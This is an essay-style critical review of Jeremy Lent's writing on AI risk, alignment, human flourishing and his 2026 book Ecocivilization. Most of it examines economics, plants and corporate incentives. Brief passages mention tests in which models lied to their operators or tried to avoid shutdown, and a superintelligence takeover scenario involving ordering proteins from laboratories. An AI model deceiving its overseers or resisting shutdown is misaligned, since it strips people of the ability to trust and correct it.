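Lent applied these ideas to AI in *To Counter AI Risk, We Must Develop an Integrated Intelligence*, which Resilience published in 2023, less than seven months after ChatGPT's release. The article starts with the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Lent thinks AI systems that generate their own training data and speed up their own code have made this prospect urgent.

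Lent accepts that such a machine might kill everyone without hating people. It might, for instance, alter the atmosphere to make its processors run faster, and people would die out as orangutans are now dying out because of human activity. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of alignment research, who warned that an AI could email DNA sequences to laboratories, receive proteins in return and build artificial life. He also quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who compared humanity's position to a terminal cancer diagnosis. Lent had rejected the same comparison when Jem Bendell applied it to civilization, because there were no earlier cases to judge by. There are no earlier cases of superintelligence either, but he does not object to Tegmark's comparison.

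Lent then argues that AI theorists mistakenly assume there is only one kind of intelligence, the analytical kind that IQ tests measure and that Descartes took to be the essence of a human being. Lent calls this *conceptual intelligence*. He adds a second kind, *animate intelligence* (a deliberate pun on "AI"), by which he means the sensing and adaptive response he finds in all living things. *The Original AI*, a chapter of his book *The Web of Meaning*, describes animate intelligence in cells, plants and invertebrates. A single cell has thousands of sensors in its membrane, takes in the molecules it needs and repairs itself. In Kosmos Journal's *In Conversation*, Lent says that this intelligence shows in people's feelings, though upbringing makes those hard to trust.

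Lent argues that conceptual intelligence grows out of animate intelligence, drawing on the linguist George Lakoff, whose work on bodily metaphors had already shaped *The Patterning Instinct*. When a person or a culture consciously combines the two kinds, Lent calls the result *integrated intelligence*, which he regards as the source of compassion, integrity and wisdom. Chinese philosophers had a word, *tiren*, for knowing something with the whole body as well as the intellect.

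Lent describes a machine as capable of analysis that has no basis in bodily experience, and calls it "nothing other than a pattern recognition device". AI theorists tend to think intelligence is *substrate independent*, meaning that the same patterns could run on different material. Lent agrees that this is true of AI but denies that it is true of people. He follows the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who argues that feelings depend on the chemistry of living tissue.

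Lent thinks the alignment problem combines two questions: what people need to flourish, and how to make an AI serve those needs. Without an answer to the first, he writes, work on the second is "destined to go nowhere". He takes his answer from the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef, who held that all people have the same fundamental needs but that cultures meet them in different ways. Lent adds that people need a healthy planet. Since most people's needs already go unmet, he concludes that the economy is misaligned too, as he had argued about corporations in 2017.

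### Restricting AI and publishing its code

Lent called several policy proposals then in circulation "eminently sensible". An open letter signed by more than 30,000 people asked for a pause of at least six months. Other proposals would make developers label AI-generated material, publish all new AI source code and prove a system safe before releasing it, as drug companies must. Lent added a proposal for a UN-sponsored panel of experts, and the General Assembly set up a version of this in 2025. He wrote that the overall aim should be to restrict any further growth in AI's power until someone solves the alignment problem. He reported Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite worldwide moratorium, with military enforcement if necessary, but did not say whether he supported the use of force.

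Publishing the code conflicts with that aim. If advanced AI could kill everyone, giving every company and government the instructions for building it would make a restriction harder to enforce. The code would also reveal less than Lent hoped, because a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. Outsiders could study a system if the developer released the weights as well, but then anyone with enough computing power could run it and train away its safeguards, and nobody could recall it. A regulator with confidential access to the code and weights could inspect the system without making them public.

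### Persian, chemistry and plants

Two of Lent's examples of AI's unexpected powers are misleading. In one, he writes that a model trained to answer questions in English suddenly understood Persian "without being trained in the language". The claim probably comes from Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), who reported that language models did better than chance on a Persian question-answering test only above a certain size. But developers train such models on vast amounts of web text, some of it Persian, so the models had been trained on some Persian but not on that test. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that partial-credit scoring often shows steady improvement.

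Lent also says that ChatGPT "trained itself" in research-level chemistry. When Senator Chris Murphy made a similar claim that March, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told him that every sentence of it was incorrect. ChatGPT learned chemistry as it learned everything else, by predicting its training text, which contained a great deal of chemistry. Lent's argument depends only on the weaker but true claim that developers could not predict what their models would be able to do.

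His claims about plants have a similar problem. He defines intelligence as the ability to perceive or infer information and use it for adaptive behaviour, and by that standard plants clearly qualify. But he also says that they act "intentionally", which many botanists dispute. One of his sources is a 2006 article in which Eric Brenner and colleagues proposed a field of "plant neurobiology". The next year 36 plant scientists replied that plants have no neurons, synapses or brain. Plants contain serotonin and dopamine, as Lent says, but the same chemical can have different functions in different organisms. In 2020 Kasey Markel repeated a well-known experiment on associative learning in peas and found no evidence of it. Lent also says that plants allocate resources as a community. Four months before his essay, Justine Karst and colleagues concluded that popular claims about trees sharing resources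 through underground fungi went well beyond the evidence from forests.

### Is machine intelligence purely analytical?

Lent supports his division by matching it to others in psychology and neuroscience, above all to the two systems in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). System 1 is fast and automatic, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. The match is poor because Kahneman's System 1 includes conceptual skills that people have practised until they became automatic, such as reading a word, knowing that two plus two is four, or, for a chess master, instantly sensing a strong move. No plant or cell has these skills. Kahneman also blames System 1 for many of our errors, including stereotypes, whereas Lent wants people to listen more closely to animate intelligence. Damasio's distinction between simpler and more complex consciousness fits Lent's better, but it concerns animals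 with brains.

The comparison with Kahneman also weakens Lent's description of machines. Early AI was analytical, since programmers wrote explicit rules, and it was very bad at recognizing a cat. Neural networks succeeded because they learn from examples rather than from stated rules. In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, described them as good at System 1 and weak at System 2. Lent's own mapping would therefore put them closer to animate intelligence.

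AI theorists have also thought about intelligence more broadly than Lent allows. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which covers an octopus as well as a mathematician. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that it was easier to make machines play board games than to make them see and move like a one-year-old child. Some researchers still share Lent's complaint. Minai argues in *Bounded Alignment* (2025) that expectations about the safety of general AI should draw on existing natural intelligence.

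If Lent meant "pattern recognition device" as a limit on what machines can do, later results count against it. The month after he published the phrase, Google DeepMind presented RT-2, a model trained on web text and images as well as robot data, which could turn a written instruction into a robot's movements. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. One can still call all of this pattern recognition, but then the term also covers most of what people do. Lent should accept that more readily than most, since he wrote a book that explains human culture by an instinct for patterns.

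When Lent calls AI "nothing other than" a pattern recognizer, he makes the same move he condemns in Dawkins, whom he accuses of treating living things as "nothing but" particles in motion. Language models have billions of simple parts whose interactions produce abilities that nobody programmed, and Lent calls those abilities emergent. If he thinks a description of the parts is inadequate for a cell, he needs to explain why it is adequate for an AI.

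Lent could say that a cell works to keep itself alive and a computer doesn't. That difference is real, and RT-2 doesn't change it, because a machine can control a body without caring whether the body survives. The difference supports the view that AI has no feelings, but we can infer little from it about what AI can achieve.

### Does danger require animate intelligence?

Lent's essay implies that a machine could be dangerous without animate intelligence, since he accepts that a purely analytical one could wipe out humanity. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion about consciousness, by which he means subjective experience. He treats intelligence and consciousness as separate and argues that the danger rises with intelligence. He quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which you analyse a program, find that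 running it will destroy the human race, and then learn that it will also be conscious. Your prediction stays the same. It would also stay the same if you learned that the program lacked animate intelligence.

VanRullen discusses two ways consciousness might matter indirectly. First, a conscious AI might feel empathy and so be safer. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano calls computers without the capacity for empathy "sociopaths", the word Lent used for corporations. But VanRullen notes that human beings, who are conscious, produced nuclear weapons and global warming. Second, some advanced abilities might require consciousness, so companies would have to create it to build the most dangerous systems.

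Even Lent's point about substrates may make AI more alarming. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, agreed in 2023 that what a human brain knows is inseparable from that particular brain. This worried him because people have to pass on knowledge slowly, through language, while thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it almost at once.

### Flourishing as a goal for AI

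If the distinction between the two intelligences does not reduce the danger, its value has to lie in helping people decide what to want from AI. Lent has a good point here, because a perfectly obedient AI could still serve goals that make people's lives worse. But he exaggerates how much AI theorists had overlooked this. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, an idea he called *coherent extrapolated volition*.

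Lent also goes too far in saying that work on alignment must wait for an account of flourishing. Yudkowsky has used the example of asking an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then stop. Specifying that task does not require a theory of the good life, but nobody knows how to ensure that a superintelligence would do it without catastrophic side effects. This technical problem would remain even if everyone agreed about human needs.

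Max-Neef's list also gives a developer little guidance. He named nine needs (subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom) and suggested that transcendence might one day become universal, which may be why Lent counts ten. Apart from putting the need to stay alive first, Max-Neef did not rank the needs, so the list cannot settle what an AI should do when protection conflicts with freedom. Lent leaves out a more useful idea of Max-Neef's, the "pseudo-satisfier", which gives a false sense of having met a need. An example would be an AI companion that makes a lonely person feel better each evening but leaves them with no friends.

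A reader called donjoe0 commented under the essay that it "only vaguely gestures" at solutions and does not explain how integrated intelligence would stop a self-improving AI. The complaint is fair, since apart from the borrowed policies, Lent relies on people changing how they see themselves, perhaps prompted by the shock of AI. The Microsoft economist Glen Weyl draws a more practical conclusion from similar ideas in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025). He compares superintelligence to James Lovelock's Gaia, the idea that the living Earth regulates itself, and argues that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable.

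The most detailed attempt to make flourishing a technical goal, *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), came three years after Lent's essay. The team, which includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Oxford, compares alignment research to 20th-century psychology, which studied mental illness and neglected what makes a life go well. They want AI to support "human and ecological flourishing" as well as avoid harm, and they consider animal welfare part of the question. They give the example of a model that refuses to help build a bomb but may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, which shows that a safety rule already contains moral choices. Much of this is close to Lent's own views.

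Unlike Lent, Laukkonen and colleagues suggest changes to each stage of building a model. Developers could include more examples of good advice and of different ethical traditions in the training data, reward a model for respecting a user's long-term goals over passing impulses, and follow users over time to see whether it builds their skills or makes them dependent. Some of this has a precedent. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative group of about a thousand people to help draft principles for a model, and the model trained on them showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests. Most of the other proposals are untested, and Laukkonen and colleagues say they have no full solution.

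They also reverse Lent's order and treat control as a necessary first step. If developers can't get an AI to follow their intentions, they argue, they are unlikely to get it to promote something as complicated as flourishing. They also doubt that anyone can settle what flourishing is. Lent looks for a foundation in biology and universal needs, while they expect reasonable communities to keep disagreeing and fear that an AI with one fixed idea of the good life would become paternalistic. They would let users and communities choose their own goals within limits. That is safer than trusting a company's definition, but it gives less protection to anyone outside the community that chooses, and none to a forest unless somebody speaks for it. They warn that without careful design AI will serve the preferences of the economically powerful, a danger Lent would trace to the companies that employ several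 of them.

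## AI as an amplifier of an extractive economy, and Lent's alternative, 2026

In *Ecocivilization*, which Melville House published in May 2026, Lent proposes to replace the economic system that gives such companies their power. An ecocivilization is a society designed so that all beings can thrive on a regenerated Earth. The book, which took him five years, covers technology, farming, finance, cities, law and global governance because he thinks changing any one of them alone would fail.

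The term "ecological civilization" is older than the book. Lent learned it from David Korten, a longtime critic of corporations, and the Chinese government also uses it. In Garrison Institute's *Ecological Civilization and the End of Extractive Capitalism*, a podcast interview, Lent says that Chinese talk of ecological civilization sometimes resembles corporate greenwashing, since China has "doubled down on capitalism". He says it did so because it needs to hold its own in a militaristic, capitalist world. If so, the metaphor of harmony that he associates with China does little to explain this choice.

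### The programme

Lent takes his principles from healthy ecosystems. He would value all life for its own sake, put human dignity above capital, protect cultural diversity, make decisions at the lowest workable level, repair the injustices of colonialism and reward cooperation. Ecosystems also contain predators and parasites, so he is using values he already holds to choose which of nature's patterns to follow.

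P2P Foundation Wiki's *Ecocivilization* reproduces the four reforms Lent considers fundamental. Everyone would receive a "social dividend", his name for a universal basic income, as their share of the knowledge and infrastructure that earlier generations built. Randomly selected citizens' assemblies would deliberate on policy. Nature would have legal rights, as it has had in Ecuador's constitution since 2008. And the charter of every major corporation would expire after five years unless a randomly selected panel of the people it affects agreed that it had served "people and planet" as well as profit. The panel fixes a weakness in Lent's 2017 proposal, which relied on shareholders to enforce its standards.

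Lent says that the reforms must be adopted together, and that the existing system would capture a social dividend introduced without charter reform. Alaska is a partial counterexample. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, without changing how corporations work. Politicians have cut the payment since 2016, and the money comes from oil, but the scheme has lasted for decades on its own. That should encourage Lent, because reforms that work only together can't be introduced one at a time.

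The book recommends open-source design and distributed ownership for technology. Bollier, who writes about the commons, also lists "cosmolocal" production, in which people share designs worldwide and make the goods locally. In the Garrison interview, Lent imagines a ride-hailing service whose drivers set their own terms and can take their ratings when they leave. He also praises free plans that let people build their own tractors, though he calls such projects "tiny little glimmers".

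Lent says little about AI itself in the book. He gives two reasons in *AI and Ecocivilization* (Lent, 2026), an essay he published on 8 July after audiences on his book tour kept asking about AI. AI was changing so fast that anything he wrote would have been out of date by publication, and he thought the chapter's principles applied to AI at least as well as to other technologies. The second reason is doubtful because training a leading AI model takes enormous computing power, whereas volunteers can write an encyclopedia and a tractor plan costs almost nothing to copy. Most of the capable models that anyone can download come from companies that paid for the training, so a commons can adapt AI much more easily than create it.

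Lent's main example of a large enterprise that works differently is Mondragon, a federation of worker cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country. In Scientific American's *A new book debunks the myth of human selfishness*, he says that it employs about 80,000 people and pays nobody more than six times its lowest salary. He puts the ratio in corporate America at almost a thousand, though the usual estimate for large American firms is closer to 300, still far above Mondragon's. Mondragon has been in business since 1956, but competition has changed it. Its appliance maker Fagor went bankrupt in 2013, two of its largest cooperatives voted to leave in 2022, and most workers at its foreign subsidiaries are ordinary employees without a vote.

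Three organizations promote Lent's ideas. He founded the Liology Institute and the Deep Transformation Network, an online community of more than 5,000 people, and co-founded the Ecocivilization Coalition, which tries to put the book's proposals into practice.

### The charge of utopianism

Lent plans by *backcasting*, which means describing the future you want and then working out which steps lead there from the present. He combines it with a model of three horizons. People working on the first horizon keep the present system running and improve it slightly. On the second, they disrupt an industry without leaving the system, as Tesla did when it made electric cars popular but still depended on selling more cars. The third is a different system, and Lent thinks people who keep it in view are less likely to mistake a disruption like Tesla's for the goal.

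A reviewer for the Shepherd Express found the book's utopianism "inescapable" and thought a few malicious people could stop the transition at any stage. Lent answers such criticism by arguing that it is unrealistic to expect small improvements to be enough. He points out that humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries scientists have identified, the limits within which the Earth stays hospitable to civilization.

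This reverses the charge without answering it, since small reforms could be inadequate and a complete transformation unattainable. Backcasting cannot resolve this either, because it identifies what would have to happen, not whether anyone with the power to do it will. Michael Lewis uses the seven boundaries against Lent in Resilience's *An exchange on Jeremy Lent’s essay 'Toward an Ecocivilization'* (2026). Lewis admires the vision, but argues that people came to trust human ingenuity during two centuries of abundant fossil energy, and that crossing the boundaries should make them reconsider their priorities. If he is right, a plan to redesign every institution may depend on more capacity to act than people will have.

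Lent's best evidence that a fringe programme can win is the Mont Pelerin Society, founded in 1947 by economists whose faith in markets then seemed extreme. They built up support in universities, think tanks and the press, and by the 1980s governments were following their ideas. But rich donors who stood to gain paid for much of that work. Lent would be asking many such people to give up wealth, and he expects his movement's power to come from popular support instead. In an endorsement on Penguin Random House's website, the environmental scholar David Orr calls the book "a compass, not an itinerary". That description is fair, since Lent sets a clear direction but doesn't explain who would enact his programme.

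### Windigo's Law

Lent names the present system after the Windigo, a monster in Ojibwe stories that has a heart of ice, grows hungrier the more it eats, and turns anyone it bites into another Windigo. His *Windigo's Law* holds that "capital will never cease to exploit any new opportunity" in its search for greater returns. An entrepreneur with a good idea needs investors, who will invest only if they expect a profit. Success then brings more pressure to make money quickly and stay ahead of competitors. This extends his earlier argument about corporations to anything that needs their money.

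The law implies that companies will develop whichever AI abilities pay best, so AI will intensify the metacrisis regardless of the good it could have done. In 2023 Lent credited this idea of AI as an accelerant to the social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger. In organism.earth's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, a conversation from that May, Schmachtenberger and the podcaster Nate Hagens combined Hagens's work on energy and money with Schmachtenberger's on existential risk. The episode description from Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification, includes the question of how AI might both speed up the whole metacrisis and add new risks to it.

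In 2023, Lent's argument centred on human extinction. His 2026 essay mentions tests in which models lied to their operators or tried to avoid being shut down, but it is mostly about harms that technology companies already cause and that AI could make worse.

One is "digital feudalism", in which a few people own the machines that do the work and everyone else depends on them. Lent's evidence about the present is weak. He says that over a third of American workers are in the gig economy, which he describes as insecure contract work. Estimates that high generally include anyone who did some freelance work in the past year, while the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found in 2023 that 7.4% of workers were independent contractors in their main job. His argument about the future is better. Workers have won concessions by threatening to strike, but the threat doesn't work if the owner can do without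 them. Losing that power would produce the social half of his Technosplit without genetic enhancement. The argument also explains why he wants a social dividend, which would give people a claim on the economy's output whether or not anyone needed their labour.

Lent also fears the loss of a shared reality, as fabricated voices and videos become indistinguishable from real ones and companies fit each person's feed to what they already believe. He writes that false news reaches six times as many people as true news. This seems to be a misreading of a 2018 study of Twitter by Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues, who found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They attributed the difference mainly to users' preference for novelty rather than to bots. AI can also reduce false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had believers in conspiracy theories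 discuss them with GPT-4, and the participants' belief fell by about a fifth on average and remained lower two months later. Lent could reply that a company earns nothing by correcting people. That is a reasonable worry about how firms will use AI, but it does not support his claim that AI counterbalances none of the forces behind the crisis.

### Does efficiency always raise total use?

Lent argues that AI will not help people use fewer resources. He cites the *Jevons paradox*, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. Lent thinks efficiency gains always have this effect under capitalism, because companies use the savings to produce more.

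An example shows how much he is claiming. Suppose engineers cut the fuel a car needs per mile by 20%. If people respond to cheaper driving by driving 5% more, total fuel use still falls by 16%. Total use rises only if driving increases by more than 25%.

Economists call the lost part of an expected energy saving the *rebound effect*. Steve Sorrell and colleagues (2009) found that the direct effect for household energy in rich countries was generally below 30%. Paul Brockway and colleagues (2021) reviewed estimates for whole economies and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings. Governments that count on efficiency to cut emissions should therefore expect much smaller savings than engineers predict, though efficiency typically still saves some energy.

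Lent says that virtually every material efficiency improvement studied over fifty years ended in greater use. He names no source, but the claim resembles a finding by Magee and Devezas (2016). Their paper, *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory*, examined 57 materials and technologies, including transistors and solar cells. According to MIT, Christopher Magee's employer, it found no overall fall in the use of any of them. Population and incomes were also growing, so the rising totals do not prove that efficiency caused the increase. Magee and Devezas also identified six materials whose use did decline, most of them toxic substances, such as asbestos, that governments had restricted. These findings support Lent's view that technology alone seldom reduces consumption, but they also show that legislation can reduce it, even under capitalism.

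Other researchers question the measure. Breakthrough Institute's *How Much Does Material Consumption Matter for the Environment?* points out that materials differ in the harm they do. Making more solar panels, for example, uses more material but can replace coal. Andrew McAfee, also of MIT, goes further, calling dematerialization "the best environmental news in the world" in Eastwood's *Why economic growth hasn’t ruined the planet*. He relies heavily on falling American use of many materials, but such figures can miss the materials used to make imported goods.

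AI may prove to be one of the better examples of the extractive economy Lent describes. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an unusually cheap model in January 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed it by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. He predicted that AI would become a commodity "we just can't get enough of", which resembles the Ojibwe description of the Windigo as a monster that is never full.

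### Attachment hacking

The philosopher Zak Stein thinks AI companies are learning to capture people's affections, as social media companies learned to capture their attention. He calls this *attachment hacking*. The instinct that bonds infants to the people who care for them also makes adults respond to anything that seems to understand them. A company that trains an assistant to keep users talking may therefore teach it to imitate care. Stein worries about the rare users who lose touch with reality, but more about the many who gradually come to confide in a chatbot instead of a friend.

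Lent adds, citing the Center for Humane Technology, that therapy and companionship have become the most popular use of AI. The claim probably goes back to Marc Zao-Sanders, who ranked them first in a 2025 article for *Harvard Business Review*. He used posts in online forums such as Reddit, where people are more likely to describe an intimate conversation than a routine task such as shortening an email.

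Records of what people type to chatbots show a different pattern. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, classified more than a million messages and found that 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% games and role play. Anthropic reported the same year that 2.9% of conversations with its model Claude were about emotional needs, and that companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5%. Neither study covers companion apps, which are popular with young people. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion at least once.

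Stein's argument doesn't depend on the ranking. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so 1.9% is nearly 50 million messages a day. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) followed almost a thousand people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

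### Must well-meant firms yield to profit?

Lent says even the best-intentioned projects will succumb if developed within capitalism. His example is OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later put its commercial arm under the nonprofit's board. When the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees and investors forced his return within days. In 2025 the company reorganized so that investors could hold ordinary shares, but the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the equity and the right to appoint directors. Lent therefore exaggerates when he says the safeguards "basically got demolished", though they did fail the one time the board tried to use them against the company's leader.

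Anthropic is harder for Lent to explain. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first large stage of building one, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A company that always obeyed Windigo's Law would not give up that time during a race. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

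So a firm can restrain itself, at least briefly, though the restraint may achieve very little. Lent could accept both points. In *Our Civilization's Disease Has a Name* (Resilience, 2026), he argues that the system selects for certain behaviour whatever the people in it intend, and that companies which put other things ahead of profit lose to rivals that don't. This is persuasive as a description of a tendency but hard to defend as a law, because Mondragon has put its workers first for seventy years and still exists. Lent could protect the law by calling every delay a publicity exercise and every surviving cooperative a temporary exception, but then no evidence could count against it.

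### Will the danger change people's minds?

In 2023 Lent hoped that AI, an "alien intelligence" of our own making, might unite humanity as an invasion from space would. Climate change had not done so, he argued, because it is slow and complex, and human brains evolved to respond to immediate threats. He returned to the idea in July 2026, writing that the dangers of AI might catalyze a turn towards a fairer society. He planned two further essays, one on the opportunities AI may offer people working for that change and one on what it would mean to align AI with the flourishing of humans and other life.

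The alarm he hoped for has partly arrived. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) describes the week in September when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Some people dismissed even that as a publicity stunt. Bill McKibben, who has campaigned on climate change for decades, interrupted his newsletter to write about AI. In *A human environmentalism* (McKibben, 2026), he objects to AI's demand for electricity and its effect on what it means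 to be human, though he still considers the greenhouse effect by far the biggest threat.

People want a much narrower response than Lent does. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December. In Lent's scheme, these are first-horizon measures, which would make AI safer but leave the economy as it is. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a comparable scare, led within a year to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Both were valuable, but neither changed either country's economic system.

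Lent's hope also brings him closer to Jem Bendell, who told him in 2019 that bleak forecasts can make people bolder. Lent can still distinguish a danger that people might avert from a collapse they believe is inevitable, but he now relies partly on fear to move people to act.

Bendell (2025), in *After the Alarm*, is calmer about AI than Lent is. He has used it to plan travel, build a chatbot based on his book and choose a surgeon for his kitten's knee, and he notes that activists use it to track pollution, deforestation and corruption. He divides the risks into environmental, consumer, societal, existential and governance risks, and thinks many of them call for better policy and education, not for rejecting the technology. Lent sees "systematic inevitability", but Bendell writes that "commercial dynamics are not forces of nature" and that people can influence them.

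Bendell advises avoiding the big American companies and running DeepSeek's open models on servers that a nonprofit controls. He cites an analysis that puts DeepSeek's energy use at 2% to 10% of its main American rivals'. Such comparisons depend heavily on the model and the task, and greater efficiency can increase the use of AI so much that total energy use rises (the Jevons paradox). DeepSeek is also a product of capital, since a Chinese hedge fund financed it. But a nonprofit can still use its models for other ends, which is evidence against the strictest reading of Windigo's Law. Moving to another server would not reduce the existential risk that Bendell also lists, because a model capable of causing mass death would be just as dangerous on a nonprofit's computers.
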